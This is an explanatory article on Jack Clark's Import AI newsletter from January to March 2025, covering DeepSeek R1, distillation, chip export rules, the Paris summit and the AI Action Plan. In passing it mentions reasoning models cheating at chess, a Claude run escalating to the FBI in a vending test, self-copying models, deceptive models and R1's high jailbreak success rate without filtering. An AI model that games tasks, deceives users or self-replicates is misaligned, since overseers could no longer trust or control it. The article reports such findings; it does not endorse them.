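# Import AI from January to March 2025: DeepSeek, the Paris summit and the new US administration

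## What is Import AI, and what did it publish from January to March 2025?

Import AI is a weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written it since 2016. In a typical issue, he discusses three to six recent papers or product releases, gives his opinion of each, and ends with a short piece of science fiction. Between January and March 2025 he published eleven issues, 396 to 406. During those months the US government announced new limits on chip exports, Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and governments met in Paris to discuss AI. Anthropic sold a product and argued for particular policies in the industry Clark was writing about.

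### Clark and his stake in the subject

Clark came to AI from journalism. He says on the newsletter's subscription page that he was the world's only distributed systems reporter, at the technology news site The Register, and then its only neural network reporter, at Bloomberg. He then moved to OpenAI, where he became policy director. O'Reilly's *Jack Clark*, a short biography from those years, mentions the newsletter, so it predates Anthropic. When POLITICO interviewed him in March 2025 for *5 questions for Jack Clark* (2025), he was Anthropic's head of policy. He had also held positions outside the company. OECD's *Jack Clark*, a speaker page for a 2022 event, lists him as co-chair of the OECD's working group on classifying AI systems and as a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank.

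That OECD page put the readership at more than 25,000. YesPress' *Jack Clark*, a profile from 2026, gives more than 70,000, and reports that Clark became Anthropic's Head of Public Benefit that March. Neither source breaks down who the readers are, but some of them work on the research he covers. During the quarter he thanked the researchers behind one paper and a co-founder of the startup Prime Intellect in print for answering his questions about their work. About 50 readers came to hear him talk with the economist Tyler Cowen in San Francisco in late March, as Clark recounts in *Import AI 406* (31 March 2025). The newsletter was still running in late 2026, when *Import AI 480* came out.

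Clark says he aims to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people. He believes that closing the gap between those who know what is happening in AI and those who don't will help keep societies stable while the technology changes them. Paying subscribers can comment and see some essays early.

The trouble is that Clark is on one side of that gap himself. His employer, Anthropic, makes the Claude language models, which compete with those of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and he regularly reported comparisons between them. In *Import AI 402* (3 March 2025) he described Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,217.93, OpenAI's o3-mini with $906.86 and a human with $844.05. In *Import AI 403* (10 March 2025) the same Claude model came first on a set of tasks in the factory-building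 game Factorio, and this time an Anthropic researcher had helped to build the test. Clark gave the researcher's affiliation without adding that he works there too. He discloses his employer on the subscription page, but not in any of his items about Claude in issues 396 to 403.

Outside researchers produced nearly all of these scores, so any bias would lie in what Clark chose to cover and what he concluded from it. He did report Claude's failures. In *Import AI 399* (10 February 2025) he recommended a blog post in which neither ChatGPT nor Claude noticed something obvious in a dataset, and in his vending machine item he dwelt on a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to contact the FBI over a $2 daily fee.

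Clark's comments on policy are harder to separate from the interests of his employer, Anthropic. At the end of January Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to DeepSeek's success by calling for stronger export controls, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *DeepSeek Don't Panic*. Days later, in *Import AI 398* (3 February 2025), Clark called the response to DeepSeek "a bit overhyped", arguing that Western labs would train their next models on computing power that export controls denied to China. He may have been right, but the remark played down a competitor and assumed that export controls, which Anthropic wanted to tighten, would work.

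Clark sometimes spoke for himself and Anthropic together. In *8th March 2025* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison quoted a post in which Clark promised that "myself and @AnthropicAI will be more forthright about our views on AI". Willison wrote that he tends to ignore forecasts from AI labs that are "both raising money and trying to influence US technical policy", but he made a partial exception for Clark because of the newsletter.

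### How Clark builds an issue

An item on Intel in *Import AI 396* (20 January 2025) follows the newsletter's usual format, with a headline, a one-line gloss that is often a joke, and then an account of the paper with long quotations. Researchers at the University of Houston and elsewhere had altered the transformer, the standard design for language models, to suit Intel's Gaudi chip. They reported training GPT-style models 1.5 times as fast as an ordinary transformer on a GPU, the type of chip that most AI developers use. Clark objected that the comparison set a Gaudi chip from 2019 against an NVIDIA chip from 2017, and he suspected that the advantage would disappear against anything newer. He had emailed the researchers to confirm which Gaudi they meant.

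The last paragraph opens with the words "Why this matters", and in it Clark concluded that Intel would keep struggling against NVIDIA. His conclusion follows only partly from the paper. It also relies on his own observation that he hardly ever sees Gaudi chips in AI research.

Clark's closing paragraphs vary widely in how far they go beyond the evidence, even within one issue. Issue 403 has a sober item on GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics. MIT researchers had flagged 219 suspect questions in it and removed 110. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 405B each made 45 errors on the old version, but 2 and 17 on the cleaned one, so the faulty questions had hidden a real difference between the models. Clark concluded that unglamorous checking deserves more credit. A few paragraphs later, he described the CL1, a computer from the startup Cortical Labs in which living neurons grow across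 a silicon chip and survive for up to six months. He suggested that one of its first big customers might be a front company run by an AI, possibly by 2030, and said he was not joking.

He also writes quickly and makes mistakes, so his headlines and subheadings are not a safe source for figures. The DeepSeek headline in *Import AI 397* (27 January 2025) has "800lk tokens", but the item itself has 800,000 samples, which is a very different quantity. In issue 402, a subheading refers to differences between Intel and AMD, but the comparison is between AMD and NVIDIA.

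Some issues open with an essay under the title "Import A-Idea", which Clark calls "an occasional longer form essay series" in *Import AI 410* (2025). The one in issue 397 is about inequality. He argued that getting useful work out of an AI system had taken technical skill and careful instructions a few years earlier, but that now people only had to ask. The difference between them, he thought, was whether they were curious and bold enough to keep asking. Because curiosity is unevenly distributed and few institutions nurture it, he expected a small group to get a vast amount done with AI while everyone else looked on.

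Two items from the week before, in issue 396, offer some support for the same idea. Clark reported that a hardware novice had built a small nuclear fusion device in a kitchen in 36 hours with Claude's help. He also described an experiment by the programmer Max Woolf, who gave Claude 3.5 a small coding problem and then repeatedly told it to write better code. After four rounds, the program ran 99.7 times as fast as the first attempt. A much more careful set of instructions produced a 58.7-fold gain immediately, but ended at 95.4 after further rounds, some of which made the program slower. This suggests that skilled prompting helps at first, but persistence can catch up. One user's story on Twitter and a test of one model on one problem are thin evidence for a theory of who will prosper, and Clark himself wished for more experiments.

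Every issue closes with "Tech Tales", a short story by Clark followed by a note on what inspired it. The subject line can list the story among the news items, so readers may mistake it for news. In the full title of issue 398, "AI versus the Intelligence Community" appears between a piece on DeepMind and one on a Chinese model. The phrase refers to the story, which Clark wrote as a secret government memo with redactions.

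In the memo, officials have discovered that powerful models can detect apparent gaps in published science and begin to work out the classified parts. The output of LLaMa-10, a fictional future model from Meta, starts to include this classified science. The officials spread the idea that the model's strange physics is a by-product of clumsy safety training. They then release a large amount of genuine research, selected to lead the next models away from the secrets. This works until a Chinese developer trains a model called BLOSSOM-8 on a state-controlled dataset that includes stolen material. The story is invented, but Meta and its Llama models are real, and the dry official format makes an excerpt easy to misread. In a note at the end, Clark gives his own view that the intelligence community is "wholly unprepared" for AI to give rare skills to large numbers of people, an opinion he did not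 include in the news items.

### The quarter's issues and events

Four terms come up throughout the quarter. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run a model. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion in 2025 on data centres to supply it, which Clark compared with the $10 billion cost of the James Webb telescope. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out a long line of working before it answers. Developers train it by rewarding correct results on problems such as mathematics and code, according to *Top Stories of 2025*, a review by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The written working is the model's *chain of thought*, and producing it can take a lot of compute. Clark noted in *Import AI 395* (2024) that the best-scoring version of OpenAI's o3 used 170 times as much compute as the low-scoring one. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone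 can download and run. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was open-weight, but Kimi k1.5, from the Chinese startup Moonshot, was not.

In the table, "distributed training" means training one model across computers in several distant places instead of in one data centre. "Distillation" means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

| Issue | Date in 2025 | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 396 | 20 January | Microsoft's data centre spending; Intel's Gaudi chip; a home-built fusion device |
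| 397 | 27 January | DeepSeek R1; essay on curiosity and inequality; computer vision for sea drones |
| 398 | 3 February | Distributed training at DeepMind; models that copy themselves; gradual loss of human control; Kimi k1.5 |
| 399 | 10 February | Training data made with R1; a reasoning model from 1,000 examples; Apple's driving simulator |
| 400 | 17 February | When distillation pays; R1 writing code for GPUs; a giant chip from Cerebras |
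| 401 | 24 February | Reasoning models that cheat at chess; AI-written GPU code; household robots; a model of DNA |
| 402 | 3 March | A harder reasoning test from DeepMind; AMD against NVIDIA; the vending machine test |
| 403 | 10 March | Factorio as a test; the cleaned mathematics test; Russian drones; living neurons on a chip |
| 404 | 17 March | Scaling laws for distributed training; old warnings about misaligned AI and recent evidence for them |
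| 405 | 24 March | Essay on timelines (estimates of when very powerful AI will arrive); the length of tasks that AI can complete |
| 406 | 31 March | AI that automates AI research; debugging tools for coding models; robot hands |

Most items on the list are about research. Government decisions seldom get their own item, and Clark's views on policy mostly appear as conclusions he draws from technical papers.

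Clark regularly covered hardware and read the results carefully. *Import AI 400* (17 February 2025) covers a Microsoft paper in which a single Cerebras chip performed one basic operation 606 times as fast as an NVIDIA A100. Clark pointed out that the Cerebras chip is physically far larger, so the two were not quite comparable. In issue 402 he discussed tests on Frontier, an American supercomputer with AMD chips. Relative to a baseline of 512 processors, efficiency was 88.3% on 8,192 processors and 53.5% on 32,768. He blamed AMD's immature software for much of its weakness against NVIDIA, but warned that the researchers had tested the AMD machine at a much larger scale than the NVIDIA ones.

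Clark was more willing to extrapolate about war. Chinese teams won three of the five contests at a workshop on computer vision at sea, and in issue 397 he asked how soon such methods would appear on cheap naval drones. Issue 403 describes a system from Russia's Skolkovo Institute in which one model solves a puzzle ("fly through the gate with the number equal to 2+2") and a second steers the drone. The researchers had flown it only in simulation, but Clark called it a proof of concept for "an inevitable future". His argument, which is plausible but draws little on the paper, was that the war in Ukraine shows jamming gives armies a strong motive to let drones act alone.

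Clark changed his mind about robots as results came in. In *Import AI 401* (24 February 2025), he was more hopeful about household robots after the startup Figure showed its humanoid robots putting away groceries. Five weeks later, in issue 406, he reported on a humanoid with many-fingered hands that passed an object from one hand to the other in 52.5% of attempts, and concluded that simple robots with pincers would arrive well before robots with useful hands.

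The main outside events of the quarter fell on these dates:

- 13 January: the US government announces the diffusion rule, on exports of advanced AI chips and model weights.
- 20 January: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety.
- 20 January: DeepSeek releases R1.
- 10–11 February: Paris hosts the AI Action Summit.
- 15 March: public comment closes on the AI Action Plan, the new administration's AI policy plan.

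Clark published no issue between 23 December and 20 January, then published one every Monday to the end of March. The diffusion rule came out during the break. Issue 396 appeared on 20 January, the day of the inauguration and of R1's release, but discusses neither. That week, in *AI #100* (2025), Mowshowitz thought it "at least non-crazy" to call R1 the most important thing that happened on 20 January. Clark covered R1 a week later, in issue 397, and put it in the headline.

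## Why did Import AI say DeepSeek R1 guaranteed the spread of powerful AI?

DeepSeek released R1, its open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. By the end of the month the company's app had topped Apple's App Store and "roiled U.S. markets", NBC DFW reported. In issue 397, Clark said people were missing the bigger story, which was that DeepSeek had shown that a fairly small set of examples could turn other companies' models into reasoning models. He wrote in his headline that "AI proliferation is guaranteed", meaning that powerful AI would spread beyond the few companies that first built it.

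### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started from V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments). DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, to test whether V3-Base could learn to reason by trial and error, with no worked examples to imitate.

For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program then checked each final answer against the known one, or ran the code against tests, and gave a reward of 1 or 0. (A smaller check covered the format of the answer.) Training made the model more likely to write attempts that did better than the rest of their group, in proportion to this quantity:

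advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, none scores better than the others, so the model learns nothing about the answer. The method therefore needs a starting model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

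V3-Base was strong enough. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, the score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1-Zero wrote longer and longer chains of thought and began to recheck its own work, but the results were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand long chains of thought. Most of the raw material came from R1-Zero, and human annotators and another DeepSeek model rewrote it in a readable style.
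2. They ran reinforcement learning, the same trial and error, on problems with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science and logic. They added a reward for sticking to one language.
3. They had the resulting model answer many problems several times and kept only the correct answers, about 600,000 in all. They added about 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other general tasks, then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole set.
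4. They ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

Clark's summary leaves out the last step, but his argument depends only on the 800,000 samples, which were cheap to make. In a revised version of the paper, published after Clark's article, Guo and colleagues put the cost of the samples at about $10,000, out of a total of $294,000 for R1-Zero, the samples and R1. The total excludes the cost of training V3-Base.

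The researchers then distilled R1 into six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, by fine-tuning them on the same samples without reinforcement learning. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's 79.8%. When they instead trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored only 47.0%, so distillation worked much better than learning to reason from scratch for a model of that size.

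### Clark's argument

Clark's case in issue 397 comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. About 800,000 samples, each with a question, a chain of thought and an answer, can turn a good ordinary model into a reasoning model.
2. A strong reasoning model can supply the samples. OpenAI had made them hard to collect by hiding its models' chains of thought.
3. R1 shows its chains of thought, and its weights are "floating around the internet", where nobody can recall them.

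Clark therefore concluded that controls on compute or on access to closed models "have become moot", and that AI capabilities worldwide had taken "a one-way ratchet forward". He added that DeepSeek had published its method, so others could train their own models to reason and generate their own samples. He pointed to a YouTube video in which someone had done this with a Llama model.

The word "guaranteed" appears only in the headline, but Clark repeated the claim two weeks later in issue 399, writing that R1's release "meant that AI proliferation was guaranteed".

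His premises support the conclusion about closed models well, because people can get chains of thought from R1 if OpenAI hides its own. But the premises don't support the conclusion about compute. Clark wrote that the recipe works on a "sufficiently powerful base model", which somebody has to train first. Alibaba and Meta, two very large companies, trained the Qwen and Llama models. Anyone without their computing power can add reasoning only to models that others choose to release.

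Open weights do weaken another form of control, which Clark did not discuss. DeepSeek runs a separate filtering system on its own service, but people who download R1 get it without the filter. In safety tests, Guo and colleagues reported that R1 gave unsafe responses to 4.3% of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) with the filter and 85.9% without it.

### The evidence Clark added in February

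Clark thought the startup Prime Intellect had "proved this out" with SYNTHETIC-1, which he described in issue 399 as 1.4 million reasoning examples with chains of thought from R1. He was slightly early, because when Prime Intellect announced the project on 6 February (*SYNTHETIC-1*, 2025), it released 1.4 million tasks with ways to check the answers and asked the public to contribute computers to generate R1's responses. More than half of the tasks were mathematics problems.

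Prime Intellect published the responses two weeks later in *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025). Contributors had generated two million, of which about 900,000 passed the checks. The company used this data to fine-tune a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The resulting model did better than similar models trained on 17,000 and 114,000 samples, except in Python programming contests. So a month after R1's release, a startup using other people's computers had made a larger set of samples than DeepSeek's own. This is good evidence for Clark's second and third premises. The work still took powerful hardware, since Prime Intellect ran R1 on machines with eight H200 GPUs each.

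The same issue covered *s1*, a test of how few samples are enough. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write a chain of thought for each. They discarded faulty entries and any question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. From these they picked 1,000, spread over 50 subject areas and weighted towards long chains of thought. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours, as Clark reported.

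They also found a simple way to make the model think for longer. When the model is about to stop, the software blocks the stop signal and adds the word "Wait", and the model often then finds its own mistake. This raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30.

The table compares s1 with the models DeepSeek trained, using scores reported by Muennighoff and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues. MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

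| Model | Training in reasoning | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, standard version | None added | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 32B | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| s1 (Qwen 32B) | 1,000 samples from Gemini | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 800,000 samples from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 | All four steps | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

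A thousand samples can clearly achieve a lot, which strengthens Clark's first premise. But s1 fits the rest of his argument less well, because its chains of thought came from Gemini, a closed model that Google offered through a paid or free online service. Researchers could therefore already copy reasoning without R1. R1 was still useful, since a later version, s1.1, used its chains of thought and performed better.

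Only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers in the s1 set were correct, but training on them still improved the model. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already learned to reason from its original training data, and that their fine-tuning "just activates it". If they are right, a small set of samples can bring out abilities a base model already has, but the base model limits how much it can improve. Building a better base model still takes a lot of compute.

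In issue 400, Clark turned to a study of distillation from Apple. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. They wanted to know when a small model learns more from a teacher than from ordinary training on text. Much depends on who pays for the teacher. In the most expensive case, the compute needed is roughly

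3·F(N_S)·D_S + F(N_T)·D_S + 3·F(N_T)·D_T

where F(N) is the compute that a model with N parameters uses to process one token, and D is the number of training tokens. S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The sum covers training the student, running the teacher on the student's data, and training the teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation works better than ordinary training if the teacher already exists or will be used for several students. Ordinary training catches up with enough data and compute, and the larger the student, the more it takes. If a lab has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training works better. If the teacher is too capable for the student to imitate, the student ends up worse.

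Clark took this as a sign that "the science of proliferation is coming together before our eyes". The cost formula helps explain why releasing a strong model matters so much, since everyone else gets a teacher without having to train one. But Apple's students were trained from scratch on the teacher's exact probabilities for every next token, while DeepSeek's were already trained models that learned from text generated by R1. Clark blurred the difference by presenting the study as a guide to choosing between distillation and fine-tuning, when it compared distillation with ordinary pretraining. The results don't show how much samples from R1 can improve a Qwen or Llama model.

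### Does compute still matter?

Between these two issues and his original article, Clark had already qualified his claim. In issue 398 he covered Kimi k1.5, the closed reasoning model from Moonshot. According to the scores he listed, it came close to R1 without matching it:

| Test | Kimi k1.5 | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.4 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.5 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
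| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 62.5 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

Clark concluded that China had several teams able to build such models. This route to proliferation differs from the one in issue 397, because Moonshot used its own reinforcement learning and did not need R1's weights. But in the same paragraph he called the response to DeepSeek "a bit overhyped" because "compute still matters".

The two positions are consistent if "proliferation" means that each level of ability spreads some time after the leaders reach it. On that reading, R1 guaranteed the spread of reasoning at about the level of o1, while compute still determined who got further. But then controls on compute are not moot, because they can affect who develops the next ability even though they cannot take back one that is already public. Clark relied on this when he played down DeepSeek a week later.

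DeepSeek's own experience supports the more cautious view. Guo and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on AIME. They saw gains when they moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics also improved, but only to 22.3%. They concluded that distillation is economical, but that further progress may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

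Amodei defended export controls along similar lines in an essay of 29 January responding to DeepSeek. In the copy discussed on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he accepted that DeepSeek had come close to the best American models in some respects and at lower cost. But he called many claims about the threat to American leadership "greatly overstated" and argued that the controls had become even more important. In a passage quoted in Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, he wrote that DeepSeek's model was close to American models "7-10 months older". He thought DeepSeek had made roughly the progress one would expect of a good lab as costs fell, and that the controls were slowing it down.

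One reader in the LessWrong discussion reasonably asked whether Amodei was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, which the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, considered much more important than R1. R1-Zero also matters to Clark's argument, because it learned to reason without copying anyone's chains of thought. Training it from V3-Base cost about $202,000 in computing time. Even if every company hid its models' reasoning, a lab with a strong base model and enough checkable problems could produce its own chains of thought. R1-Zero therefore supports Clark's conclusion better than the 800,000 samples he emphasised.

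On the day of Amodei's essay, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued the opposite, that the controls might be speeding up China's progress because a shortage of chips pushes engineers to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek's training method gives this some support. It doesn't need the second large model that the usual method uses to estimate future rewards, and Guo and colleagues recommend it especially for labs with "constrained resources". But a lab with more chips can use the same method and get more from it. The dispute is about what DeepSeek would have achieved with unlimited chips, which R1 alone cannot show.

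### The later record

Clark also wrote in issue 399 that DeepSeek was "widely thought" to have trained partly on chains of thought from OpenAI's o1. This seems to conflict with his earlier remark that OpenAI hid them.

In the revised paper, Guo and colleagues give a partial answer. They say they trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately add text from OpenAI's models. But some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. The researchers also point to Qwen's mathematics model, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. It could not have been trained on o1's reasoning, yet it improved with reinforcement learning. This shows that the method can work without copying, but doesn't prove that DeepSeek copied nothing when it built R1.

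The supply of open samples kept growing, as Clark had predicted. In July 2025, Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) offered four million checked chains of thought. Contributors had added more than 1,250 GPUs in three days, including consumer 4090 graphics cards. The company had split the model across several machines, so contributors didn't each need a machine large enough to run all of it.

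Closed models were still worth copying after R1's release. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese labs of large-scale distillation. If the accusation is correct, free access to R1 and its successors had not given those labs everything they wanted. Open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones in late 2026.

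## What did it say about the chip rule, the new administration, the Paris summit and the Action Plan?

No item in issues 396 to 406 covered the diffusion rule, the revocation of Executive Order 14110, the Paris summit or the call for submissions to the AI Action Plan, and Clark never explained why. Anthropic, where he was head of policy, took public positions on chips, the summit and the plan during the same months. Clark came closest to these debates in two items about distributed training, which he thought could undermine policies that depend on monitoring or limiting compute.

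### The diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, announced the rule a week before President Biden left office. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), a law firm's summary, it created a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced AI chips. The exceptions and limits depended on the destination:

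- **Tier 1** was the United States and 18 close allies, where buyers faced few restrictions.
- **Tier 2** was most of the world. Each country had a basic cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with larger allowances for companies that met security conditions. A buyer could import up to about 1,700 NVIDIA H100 chips a year without a licence.
- **Tier 3** was China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, which could buy almost nothing.

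Officials could not watch every data centre, so they tried to reduce the number of spare chips that might reach China, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework* by the Washington think tank CSIS. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* says that Tier 1 companies could get permission to exceed the caps in Tier 2 only if they kept 75% of their AI computing power in Tier 1 countries.

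BIS also restricted exports of model weights for the first time. Developers could not send Tier 3 countries the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt, so the rule would not have stopped an American company from releasing a rival to R1.

Anthropic wanted a stricter version of the chip rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April, "strongly supports" the rule and asks the administration to keep it. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), published a day later, proposes letting Tier 2 countries with secure data centres get more chips through agreements between governments, lowering the limit on purchases without a licence, and increasing funding for enforcement. The existing limit allowed a purchase worth about $40 million, and Anthropic feared that smugglers would place several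 orders just below it.

Anthropic's argument about costs was less convincing. It estimated that by 2027 training could cost ten times as much on older chips, because computing power doubles every two years. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes more than six and a half years, so the estimate applies to a lab still using chips from about 2020. DeepSeek had trained V3 on the H800, a more recent chip. Anthropic also described smugglers hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packing them alongside live lobsters. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* reported that NVIDIA, whose sales the rule would have limited, publicly criticised the post.

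In April, seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary to withdraw the rule. BIS announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS objected that the rule was a burden on companies and an insult to dozens of countries placed in the second tier. It promised a replacement and issued guidance the same day on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips. Anthropic had lost the argument over the worldwide system, but the older controls on sales to China remained.

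### Executive Order 14110 and its replacement

Biden's October 2023 order had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make AI companies give the government information. Two groups had to report to the Commerce Department:

- Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to describe the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.
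- Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity. The order defined a cluster as connected machines in a single data centre with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s.

These duties lapsed when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the revocation did not automatically undo everything agencies had already done under it. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed his advisers to review those actions and write an action plan for American leadership in AI. The order's text appears in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The Commerce Department kept its AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

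Clark's only item about policy for the new administration was a summary, in issue 396, of a blog post in which Microsoft urged Trump to fund basic research and computing resources, help American companies expand abroad, and encourage the use of American AI over Chinese systems. Clark did not say whether he agreed. He was more interested in the scale of Microsoft's spending, which he took as evidence that private companies, rather than governments, were building a geopolitically important technology.

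### The Paris summit

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February. Britain had begun the series in 2023 with a meeting at Bletchley Park about the most serious risks from AI. The French hosts kept safety on the agenda but gave more attention to adoption, investment, jobs, energy use and access for poorer countries.

President Emmanuel Macron made a partly economic case, arguing that Europe had to invest and simplify its rules to compete with the United States and China. He announced €109 billion of planned private investment in French AI. The hosts also wanted more countries to share in the benefits of AI, and they helped launch Current AI, a public-interest AI fund with an initial $400 million. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration calling for AI that is open, inclusive and safe.

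The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris summit's declaration. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vice President JD Vance, by contrast, warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, and said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

Anthropic praised the French government for bringing people together but called the summit a "missed opportunity". It wanted the next one to focus on keeping democracies ahead, on security risks and on the economic disruption AI might cause. Anthropic shared Vance's concern about authoritarian governments but wanted more government involvement in safety. More than 16 companies had promised to follow safety plans, and Anthropic argued that governments should enforce transparency about those plans and help measure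 the risks, including through outside evaluators. This would have restored some of the information the government lost when Executive Order 14110 was revoked, although Anthropic did not mention the order.

The same statement called for governments to pay more attention to the supply chain for AI, which supported Anthropic's interest in chip controls. But its criticism of the summit went beyond limiting Chinese competition. It also cited evidence that does not help Anthropic sell its product, including the company's own finding that AI models can deceive their users.

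Issue 399 came out on the opening day of the Paris summit. Its closest item to safety policy was about the funder Open Philanthropy, which planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. A week earlier, in issue 398, Clark had written that China and the United States would "have to work together" on the risk of models copying themselves. He did not connect this to the summit, though both governments were about to send representatives there.

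### The AI Action Plan

The government asked for comments on 6 February and accepted them until 15 March. It received more than 10,000, according to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026).

Anthropic submitted its proposals on 6 March. It called the chip diffusion rule a foundation for further policy but wanted a lower limit on purchases without a licence. It also proposed requiring countries with large data centres to act against smuggling and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). OpenAI submitted its proposals on 13 March. It wanted to keep three tiers of countries but use them more actively to spread American AI, and it asked for protection from state laws.

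The table compares their main requests with the plan that the White House published on 23 July.

| Subject | Anthropic's request | OpenAI's request | July plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | A stricter diffusion rule | Three tiers, with more countries eligible for the first | Stronger enforcement and work on location checks for chips |
| Model testing | Government tests for national security risks | Voluntary cooperation with the federal government | Government evaluations for national security risks |
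| State AI laws | No request | Federal protection from them | Limits on some federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules |
| Copyright | No request | Freedom to train on copyrighted works | No measure |
| Electricity | 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027 | Faster construction of energy and computing infrastructure | Faster permits and a stronger grid |

Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 federal actions in the plan, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Both companies got some of what they wanted, but their submissions may not have been the reason. In January, Microsoft had made a similar case for exporting American AI in the post Clark covered. Trump signed an order to promote those exports on the day the plan came out, and the government lists the order on its *AI Action Plan* page.

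Anthropic welcomed much of the plan but objected to the administration's decision earlier that month to let NVIDIA resume selling its H20 chip to China. So although the plan supported export controls, it was still unclear which chips the administration would keep from Chinese buyers.

In the two issues after the deadline, Clark did not mention the submissions. In *Import AI 405* (24 March 2025), he gave examples of policies he had supported. Several matched Anthropic's requests on testing, electricity and security, but none concerned export controls. He referred to "this Presidential Administration" only to say when he expected powerful AI to arrive.

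### How distributed training works

Companies usually train large models in one data centre because the chips have to communicate constantly. Each chip processes some of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine their results before taking the next step. If they were in different cities, connected by ordinary internet, they would spend much of their time waiting.

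DeepMind had already developed a method called DiLoCo to reduce this waiting. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before contacting the others. The software then averages the changes:

average change = (1/M) × sum over all sites of (θ_old − θ_site)

Here M is the number of sites, θ_old is the set of parameters they all started with, and θ_site is one site's parameters after its own training. The software uses the average to update the shared model, and the sites begin another round.

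In issue 398, Clark covered an improved version, Streaming DiLoCo, which makes three changes:

1. The sites exchange one part of the model at a time, so they never have to send all of it at once.
2. They continue training while the exchange takes place.
3. They send each number in the update using 4 bits instead of 32, but keep the higher precision for their own calculations.

A complete update for a model with 10 billion parameters takes 40 gigabytes at 32 bits per number and 5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Sending it in parts spreads those 5 gigabytes over time. DeepMind reported that the method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training and produced models of similar quality.

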